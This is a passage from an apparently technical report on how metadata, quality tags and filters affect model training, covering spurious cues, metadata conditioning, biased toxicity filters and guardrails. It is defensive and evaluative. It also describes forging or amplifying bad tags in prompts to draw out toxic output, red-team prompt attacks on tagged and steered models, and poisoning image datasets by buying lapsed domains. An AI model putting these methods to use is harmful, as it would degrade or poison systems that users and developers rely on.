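where p̂ is the probability that the first model gave the correct target and γ is a setting. (A further factor balances the targets.) A model that relied only on the forum tag would give the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 on matching answers and 0.1 on the others. With γ = 2.75, the others would count nine times as much, the same ratio as in the exact calculation, even though the developer had never heard of the tag.

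But a model also gives a low probability to wrong targets, so this method will train hardest on the mistakes. It works best on data whose targets a developer has already checked.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, describes an alternative called invariant risk minimisation. The developer divides the data into environments, such as forum boards or time periods, and training favours relationships that support the same classifier in all of them. The developer doesn't have to name the misleading cue, but its reliability must vary between environments. If the tag agreed with 98% of verdicts on one board and 82% on another, the method could detect the difference. If the tag agreed with 90% on both, it would look as dependable as the text.

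Standard benchmarks may overestimate how well these methods work, because their validation sets usually contain plenty of examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image classifiers when data were scarce and the misleading cue was very strong in both the training and validation sets. The validation sets then had too few examples that contradicted the cue to choose settings reliably. They also tried to identify the groups with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

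Rebalancing is harder when there are several cues at once. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that every additional cue divides the data into smaller groups, and that a handful of examples can't represent a group well, however much weight they have. For example, five yes-or-no fields and two possible targets make 64 groups.

### Making examples in which the cue is wrong

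When contradicting examples are scarce or missing, a developer can make them. This is easy if the metadata field is separate from the content. For example, each forum answer can appear twice in training, once with the tag and once without. Every combination of tag and verdict then has 500 examples, and the tag's reliability falls to 0.5. Unlike deletion, this gives the model practice at ignoring the tag. It doesn't affect the signatures, though, because copying an answer also copies its signature.

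Anders and colleagues do something similar with pictures by adding the suspicious feature, such as a watermark, to examples from every category and continuing training. They also describe a version that needs almost no training. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the network's internal activity on pictures with and without the watermark. The direction that separates the two estimates the watermark's signal, and an added layer can then suppress that signal.

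If the cue is hard to isolate, a generative model can produce altered pictures. Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes the smallest change to a picture that would flip the classifier's decision, then adds the altered picture to the training data. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, it was the most consistently effective repair and the only method they tested that didn't need group labels. Bender had helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

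For language models, Jia and Wu suggest weakening the correlation between field and target, but as with deletion, they didn't test this on a model that already followed the notes. Their experiments with less reliable notes are encouraging, since Qwen3 rarely followed a misleading note after training on science questions with p = 0.5. Smaller reductions helped too. On mathematics questions without notes, the three models averaged 53 to 61% after training with p = 0.98, and 67 to 81% with p = 0.90. But each of these models had trained at its own level of reliability from the start of fine-tuning.

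Jia and Wu tested two easier repairs, and both failed. The first was to tell the models to ignore the notes, but Qwen3 still followed a misplaced note on 97.0% of questions and Gemma on 100%. Control models given the same instruction answered 78.0% and 86.3% of questions correctly, so the instruction itself didn't confuse the models.

The second was counter-training, in which every training example included an instruction to ignore the notes. The models still followed misplaced notes on 99.4 to 99.9% of questions. Counter-training failed because the notes in the training data still always marked the correct option, so the loss didn't penalize models for following them. It might work if some of the training notes were wrong, but this experiment didn't test that.

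Changing the training method isn't a reliable fix either. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad, scored an average of 7 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the instruction-following task when the spurious ratio was 90%. But for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 33.0% and 33.4%.

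### Choosing a repair

The table assumes that the developer knows how training uses the field and runs a paired test after repairing any field the model can see. If a field is worth keeping in the input because it will mean the same thing when the model is in use, it needs a different approach from the table's repairs.

| Fault | Repair to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Field missing or scrambled | Recover it from another record, or delete the field everywhere | A gap can itself predict the target |
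| False field used as a target, filter or weight | Correct it, and drop only what nobody can correct | The reviewer or correcting model makes its own errors |
| Captions that say little about the picture | Keep the good ones and rewrite the rest by machine | Less variety, lost names and inherited stereotypes |
| Errors concentrated on one group of people | Correct that group's records first | Dropping them would leave the model less data on the group |
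| Visible cue with no trace in the content | Delete it before training | The model may still respond to similar notes |
| Visible cue with traces in the content and enough exceptions | Reweight, or train for the worst group | A smaller effective sample and magnified label errors |
| Cue that is right in every example | Make examples in which it is wrong | Hard if the cue is part of the content |
| Trained classifier that already depends on a cue | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | Other groups may do worse, and some dependence may remain |
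| Fine-tuned language model that already depends on a cue | Repair the data and fine-tune again from the original model | The cost of another training run |

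## Training with source and quality information on purpose

The repairs described so far correct a field, delete it or stop it from predicting the answer. A developer can also deliberately keep a field in the model's input to describe documents that a filter would otherwise discard. For example, the model might train on an insulting forum post tagged as offensive. The aim is for the model to learn from the post but still write inoffensively when the developer asks it to.

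This is a form of metadata conditioning. It is less risky than Jia and Wu's reward notes, which revealed the whole answer. Here the model is trained to predict the document's own text, and a tag makes that text easier to predict but can't replace it. The model can still become dependent on the tag, and the tag can be false.

### Good and bad tags

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a language model called CTRL on documents that began with a "control code", such as the site a document came from. Users could then request a certain kind of text by starting with its code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied this idea to quality in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard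 style guide for Python code.

An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code. The researchers put a special "good" token before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained the model on everything with the ordinary pretraining loss. To generate text, they started with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero, so the model couldn't switch to bad text partway through.

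The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after training with tags. The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the results, so neither figure reflects toxicity that the classifier can't recognise.

Using the tags from the start worked better than adding them later. The model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half of training.

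### Source addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used source addresses, which most web collections already include. Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss is −log P(x | M), where x is the document and M is the address line. The model reads the address but isn't trained to predict it.
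2. For the last 10%, the documents have no address line, and the loss is −log P(x).

In early tests, training on the address tokens too, as StepFun did at first for *Step 3.5 Flash*, made the models slightly worse. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of training a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Training | Tokens | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7% |
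| Ordinary, on data selected by a quality classifier | 160 billion | 56.0% |
| Ordinary, for longer | 240 billion | 56.7% |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| MeCo, with a random string for each address | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| MeCo, with only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2% |
| Address on every document, no second stage | 160 billion | 50.3% |

MeCo therefore matched ordinary training with a third less data. The gain was uneven, with scores rising by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA and 3.3 on TruthfulQA but falling on three other tests. Gains at other model sizes were smaller, between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. When they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of data, the average score varied by only about 0.1 points, but complete runs could vary more.

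A model can become dependent on addresses, as the last row of the table shows. The model in that row skipped the second stage, so it had never seen a document without an address. On tests without addresses, it scored 5.4 points below a model trained the ordinary way. Developers who use metadata conditioning therefore have to include some training without metadata.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), an independent group, obtained mixed results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Their version of MeCo and ordinary training both scored 46.7% on nine tests, with five worked examples in each prompt. They suggest that the different data, models or testing software might explain the lack of improvement. But when they mixed documents with and without addresses throughout training, the model scored 47.8% and matched the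 ordinary model after only 60 billion tokens.

### Names or groups

The random strings did as well as the readable addresses in MeCo, which suggests that the names themselves matter little. If every address has its own string, h(M), the string identifies the same group of documents, so

P(x | h(M)) = P(x | M).

The model can learn what "7dsjuj3a-olp0" stands for from the documents that follow it. It loses only what it could have inferred from the name, such as that a site with "recipes" in its address probably publishes recipes. Such inferences would help most with rare or new sites, but they made no difference to the average score.

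Gao and colleagues conclude that the addresses help by grouping documents. They suggest that the model might learn to give more weight to useful groups, or might form a better-organised picture of the data, but they didn't establish which.

If grouping is what matters, the size of the groups should matter too. *Beyond URLs* tested this with the same design as Fan and colleagues. Placing FineWeb-Edu's quality scores before documents didn't help when the scores were rounded to 3, 4 or 5, but the same scores in steps of a tenth of a point raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%. Similarly, a set of 576 fixed combinations of topic and format labels had no effect, but open-ended labels written by a language model also gave 47.3%. Full URLs gave 47.7%.

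More metadata was not always better. A model given both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster at first but in the end performed about as well as one trained without metadata.

Grouping doesn't explain everything, however. *Beyond URLs* also placed the same five meaningless tokens before most documents. These tokens can't separate one group from another, yet the model scored 47.1%, 0.4 points higher than with ordinary training. It had apparently learned on its own to use them to track quality, because its attention to them differed between good and poor documents. The gain is small, so this evidence is weaker than the result for addresses.

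Full addresses can also give a model a shortcut. A model that has read "peanut-butter-and-jam-creme-brulee" in an address can copy "peanut" from it when predicting the recipe. *Beyond URLs* says this copying is probably why full addresses lowered the training loss so quickly. Developers should therefore judge metadata conditioning by testing the model without the metadata, rather than by its training loss.

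### When the prompt is too short

Conditioning can also make a model worse at recognizing what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages, in which the meaning of the metadata was known exactly.

Each sequence began as a single symbol, which the software expanded in five steps, each time replacing every symbol with two or three others. At every step it used one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata showed which set was used for the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half the training sequences had this metadata and half had blank placeholders.

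The researchers then gave the models the start of a sequence, without metadata, and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

| Steps revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

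The models trained with the most metadata almost always failed when given a five-symbol prompt. With prompts of 25 or 50 symbols, the models trained with one or three steps revealed outperformed the model trained without metadata by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. If x is the prompt, y is the continuation and j is the grammar, then

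P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(y | x, j) P(j | x).

The first factor is how the text continues in a known grammar, and the second is how likely each grammar is given the prompt. When the metadata reveals the grammar, the model can concentrate on the first factor and gets less practice at the second. The lost practice doesn't matter when the prompt is long enough to make the grammar obvious, but it can matter when the prompt is short.

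The average loss on sequences without metadata was nearly identical for all the models, so it did not reveal the failure. The failure is also surprisingly severe, since half the training sequences had no metadata and should have given the models practice at inferring the grammar.

The problem may be smaller with real text, because a few words are often enough to distinguish a recipe from a court report. But Fan and colleagues found a related pattern. Their model trained with addresses beat an ordinarily trained model by 1.1 points when each prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. Developers of systems that will answer short questions should test short prompts separately.

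### What false tags do in training

The random-string result suggests that a consistent error might do little harm to training. If a developer accidentally swapped the addresses of two sites throughout the data, each site's documents would still share one address. The error would show up later, when someone asked the model for text in the style of one site and got the style of the other.

Scattered errors mix the groups instead, and they affect small groups most. Suppose a collection has a million documents from 10,000 sites, and a fault replaces 10% of the addresses with ones chosen at random from the list of sites. Each site then receives about ten documents that aren't its own. This would hardly affect an encyclopedia with 2,500 documents, but a site with ten documents would keep nine and gain ten, so more than half the documents under its address would come from elsewhere. Errors in small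 groups matter because Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the most common addresses lost part of MeCo's benefit.

False quality tags have a more direct effect. Suppose 10% of the sentences in a collection are toxic, and a classifier tags each sentence as good or bad. If it gets 1% of toxic sentences and 1% of harmless ones wrong, the toxic share of the sentences tagged "good" is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.11%.

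A model that learned the data perfectly would then write toxic sentences about 0.11% of the time when given the good tag. This would rise to 2.7% with a 20% error rate, and to 10% with random tags, the same as with no tags.

Now suppose the classifier always misses one kind of insult, which makes up 1% of all sentences, and tags everything else correctly. The overall share of wrong tags is still 1%, but the toxic share of "good" sentences is 0.01 / 0.91 = 1.1%, ten times as high. All the toxic sentences tagged "good" are of this one kind, and the tag makes the model slightly more likely to write them than if it had no tags.

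These are calculations, as Gao and colleagues didn't train any models with wrong or shuffled addresses. The closest evidence is from Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with tagged definitions. Uninformative tags had no effect, and highly reliable ones led the model to absorb false definitions. The quality scores in *Beyond URLs* are only a small model's estimates, so metadata can help even when it isn't exact.

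### When a user supplies the tag

After deployment, a tag in the prompt acts as an instruction, and anyone who can write the prompt may be able to forge it. Gao and colleagues used such tags to improve the behaviour of their MeCo model. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" before the text made the model's writing less toxic. This also worked on an ordinarily trained model, but the MeCo model's toxicity was lower. Invented addresses such as "www.factquizmaster.com" raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's score barely changed.

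An address can also make a model less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with a trivia site's address. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6%. On an easy science test, the 4chan address lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 66.7%. Gao and colleagues measured toxicity only with the Wikipedia address, so these results don't show how much more offensive the 4chan address would make the model.

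The second stage of MeCo teaches the model to work without an address, but it doesn't prevent this. All these results come from models that had completed that stage and still responded to an address.

Korbak and colleagues' tags are easier to protect than website names because they are special tokens, which software can remove from anything a user types, while removing every mention of a website would be impractical. But blocking the bad tag in the model's output, as the researchers did, doesn't stop an attacker from putting one in the input. Their simulated attacks didn't test this, because the researchers always placed a good tag before the attacker's text. A commenter on a forum post also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* suggested blocking the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the bad tag.

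No such protection is secure if attackers have their own copy of the model. They can insert any tag they like and even strengthen its effect. Fan and colleagues describe a way to do this for harmless purposes, such as keeping a text on the subject of health. The software calculates the score of each possible next token without the tag, s₀, and with it, s₁, and then uses

s = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀).

At γ = 1, the tag has its normal effect. At γ = 1.5, a tag that normally doubles the odds of one word against another multiplies them by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The same method could amplify the effect of a bad tag.

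Before release, a developer can run the paired test with tags by giving the model the same prompts with no tag, with the most favourable tag and with the least favourable tag. The results with the least favourable tag show what a successful forger could get from the model.

### Conditioning compared with filtering

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging documents with dropping the low-scoring ones and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Models trained with tags produced less toxic language and less personal information than models trained on the filtered data, but more violations of the Python style guide.

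The filter's main disadvantage was that it made models less capable. On personal information and Python code, it moved the model's output further from that of a much more capable model than any other method did. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged models did slightly better than ordinary ones, while the filtered models did worse. However, on a test of writing working programs, only the filtered model matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

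These models were tiny by current standards, and the penalty for filtering depends on how much a filter removes. Gao and colleagues' comparison with selected data used larger models, but it wasn't a fair test either, because the same classifier had already selected the collection they started from, so a second round had less left to improve. Gao and colleagues present MeCo as something to use with filtering, not instead of it.

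Quality tags and quality filters can take the same compute to prepare, since both need a classifier to score the whole collection. A commenter on the forum post objected that tagging a whole collection and training from scratch seemed expensive compared with fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring takes little compute relative to pretraining, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model. Source addresses take no extra compute, but generated topics can take a lot. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours to have a language model write a topic for each document, roughly as many as they used to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

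A classifier's mistakes affect both filtering and tagging. If it wrongly marks a harmless page as bad, a filter removes the page and the model never learns from it. With tags, the model still learns from the page but tends to avoid writing anything similar. If the classifier misses a toxic page, both approaches treat it as good.

Tagging leaves more harmful knowledge in the model than filtering does, because the model still trains on everything. To test how easily an attacker could bring that knowledge out, Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts over ten rounds, with each round building on the most successful ones. The worst prompts they list drew an average toxicity score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. But for every method, including filtering, the attacks were still improving after ten rounds.

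The prompt that drew the most personal information from the tagged model was a list of placeholder email addresses, such as "user@aol.com, user2@aol.com". It produced 0.058 detected items per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. The tagged model may only have continued the list with more invented addresses, which the detector would also count. Developers should remove real private data before training rather than tag it, because a model trained on tagged data may still memorise it.

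## When the filter itself is biased

A filter that scores documents for quality or toxicity creates a new metadata field and immediately acts on it. The paired test can't reveal the filter's mistakes, so developers have to look for them in the documents the filter discarded.

### Base rates

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, 1% of them harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

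| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The harmful share of the collection falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but 85% of the removed documents are harmless. If π is the harmful share of the collection, c the share of harmful documents the filter catches and f its wrong-flag rate, the harmful share of what it removes is

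cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

Here, 15% of flagged documents are actually harmful. Catching every harmful document would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the proportion of harmless documents wrongly flagged to 1% would raise it to 48%.

Now suppose 50,000 of the documents are in one dialect. The harmful share is still 1%, but the wrong-flag rate for this dialect is 10%. The filter then removes 4,950 harmless documents in the dialect instead of 2,475. The wrong-flag rate for the whole collection rises only from 5% to 5.25%.

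The dialect's share of the kept documents falls only slightly, from 5% to about 4.75%, because the filter keeps 90% of the dialect's harmless documents, compared with 95% of the others. The same doubling of the discard rate reduces the dialect's share far more when a filter is strict. If the filter discarded 45% of other harmless documents and 90% of those in the dialect, the dialect's share would fall to about 1%.

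### Ratings, word lists and reference texts

Toxicity classifiers learn from people's ratings, so a prejudiced rating becomes a training target, much as a stereotyped caption does for an image model. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to this problem. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a later finding that scores from the Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female raters, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

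Cruder filters, such as blocklists, can also be biased. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web collection whose makers dropped every document containing any word on a blocklist. The list was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The paper estimates that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by content. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered subjects such as medicine, law and politics.

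A blocklist also removes long documents more often than short ones. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 100 words has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, while a page of 5,000 words has a 39% chance. Dodge and colleagues' totals fit this pattern, since the list removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because they depend on a classifier trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), who call the dialect African American Language, asked three of its speakers to read C4 texts that the same classifier had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The blocklist's 42% figure may therefore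 partly reflect how often it removed such lists.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them gave lower scores to African American Language than to White mainstream English. But the sample consisted of web texts with a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and the readers had found few real examples in that range in C4. When the researchers used texts of known origin instead, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than rap lyrics and tweets. The filters' scores therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the dialect.

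Quality classifiers may also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and used it to score 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, average scores were 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

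Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. The scores didn't distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so scoring a school lower didn't result in greater accuracy.

Later developers defined quality differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an approach in which a language model rates pages against a written definition, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb-Edu. This didn't bring back the missing dialect, African American Language. The same imperfect classifier identifies it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Some of that drop is expected from a filter for school material, since lists of search terms teach very little. Word lists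 also remain in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model whose developers used them, along with rules, to remove profanity, among other things.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports and related papers, identified eight strategies for removing harmful text before training. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four widely used filters:

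- Hatebase, a list of slurs
- the Shutterstock list of sexual words, which C4 used
- a toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training collection
- HateBERT, a classifier based on a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities

They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it. The test sentences came from web pages and mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged by the guardrails and by the two filters that flagged the most.

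| Group mentioned | Shutterstock list | Dolma classifier | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

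Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but the figures support this mainly for the Shutterstock list and the guardrails. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and HateBERT flagged less than 1% of every group. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the Shutterstock list (about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement). A guardrail is therefore more likely to block the kind of text that a word list removes before training.

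The rates don't apply to ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100% for each group, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. But the sentences were clearly a selected set, so a high rate for the Shutterstock list could mean that it flags a group often or that the other filters rarely do. The rates also don't separate harmless mentions from pornography and abuse, which may be more common in web text about some groups.

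To check the flags, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin, and one student wanted to keep it as health information. The students agreed with each other on 85% of decisions. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so 88.5% isn't an estimate for filters in general. Stranisci and colleagues don't break this figure down by group, so it doesn't show how much more often the filters wrongly flag one group than another.

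### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping a 1,000-word page because of one 20-word passage loses 980 words that nobody objected to. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They labelled the tokens in four steps:

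1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after the researchers dropped those with unreliable descriptions.
2. They labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
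3. They added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The label could then cover all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".
4. This process was too expensive for a whole pretraining collection, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens.

During pretraining, the researchers either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods preserved more of the model's ability in biology than dropping whole documents did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens reduced performance on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping documents reduced it only to the level of an unfiltered model trained with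 about 1/30 of the compute.

The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. Classifiers trained on coarser labels, for whole sentences or documents, could still pick out medical tokens, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse.

Rathi and Radford suggest compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes more medical tokens along with more harmless ones. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what remains, although the stricter filters reduced performance on everything to some extent. Lowering the threshold could work badly for a small dialect, because too little text may remain for a model to learn it. Random flips also spread errors evenly, so the experiment doesn't show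 what happens when a classifier's errors are concentrated on one group.

### The case for keeping some bad data

Even a perfectly accurate toxicity filter might remove too much. A model that has seen few insults may be worse at recognising them, and it may represent toxicity internally in ways that overlap with unrelated ideas. Suppressing toxic output would then damage other abilities.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, raising 4chan's share from 0 to 25%. They then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of damage to general ability. Lower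 is better throughout.

| Training data and steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 only, no steering | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

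The 4chan text made the model more toxic before steering but less toxic after weak steering. In the last two rows, which compare models with similar damage to general ability, the 4chan model did much better on Toxigen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, so its advantage depends on the test and the strength of steering. When the share of 4chan text went above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again.

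The benefit also varied with the later training method. Adding 10% 4chan lowered the Toxigen score from 38.86 to 27.45 after direct preference optimization, but only from 39.27 to 37.62 after ordinary fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance. Anyone who can switch the steering off gets a more toxic model than clean data would have produced.

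Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and refused ordinary questions about as often. Dropping whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

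The studies are compatible because they removed different things. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse when a prompt contains unfamiliar terms. Their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, though, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other. Insults often consist of familiar words, so a model has to recognise how the words are used. The case for keeping bad data is therefore stronger for toxic language than for dangerous technical knowledge. Metadata conditioning is another way to give a model experience of toxic language.

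### Evaluating a filter

The most direct check is to measure how often the filter flags harmless documents from each group. Reviewers judge a random sample from each group without knowing which documents the filter flagged, and the developer counts how many of the harmless ones were flagged. Samples of 100 are too small to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but 1,000 harmless documents per group would be enough.

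An automatic dialect classifier is a poor way to form the groups because it mislabeled many search terms and artists' names as dialect. Texts of known origin, such as conversation transcripts or school newspapers matched to local census data, are safer.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of what the filter removed. In the base-rate example, reading 100 removed documents would be enough to show that most were harmless. The students in Stranisci and colleagues' study considered both the harm of keeping a text and the harm of removing it, which keeps reviewers from assuming that removal is harmless. Several reviewers who know the dialect should read the same texts. The three readers in Deas and colleagues' study were all native speakers, but they agreed no better than chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes.

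Finally, the developer can train small models with and without the filter, because a plausible score may not be useful for training. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. But *FineVision* (2025), which presents an image-text dataset, found that training on everything worked better than filtering by its own quality scores. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested several standard and looser filters and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. One of those filters kept only 13% of the data, which would reduce the smallest pool from 670 million tokens to about 87 million. The amount of data left after filtering may partly explain why these results differ.

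A useful comparison includes a third model, trained after removing the same number of documents at random, to separate the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of having less data. The developer should test all three models on text from each group, since standard benchmarks contain little dialect. The developer should run these tests after any later training or steering, which reversed the ranking in Li and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes also helps, because Rathi and Radford's filters had a larger effect on larger models.

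## Deliberate tampering and records of origin

Most of the faults described so far are unintentional. An attacker may also add or change training data to alter how a model behaves, which security researchers call poisoning. Random errors are spread across the data and tend to cancel out, but an attacker can concentrate a few errors where they matter most and choose ones that the usual checks miss.

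Suppose a collection of a million captioned pictures contains 250 false captions. If they are spread at random, about one caption in 4,000 on each subject is false, and the correct captions outweigh it. An attacker could instead put all 250 on a subject with 500 pictures, making half its captions false. The overall error rate is 0.025% in both cases, and a random sample of 1,000 records has a 78% chance of containing none of the false captions. An attacker who knows that a filter uses CLIP's similarity score can also write false captions that score well.

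### Pictures that change behind their addresses

LAION-400M and many other image collections are lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads whatever pictures those addresses serve at the time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever registers a website's lapsed domain name can decide what its addresses serve. The caption in the list stays the same, so it then accompanies a picture it was not written for.

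The team examined ten collections. The share of pictures on lapsed domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en to 6.48% in a collection of faces from 2010. Buying enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about $60 in 2023. Tampering with an even smaller share can change how a model behaves. When the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of the collection and trained a CLIP model on it, they succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture.

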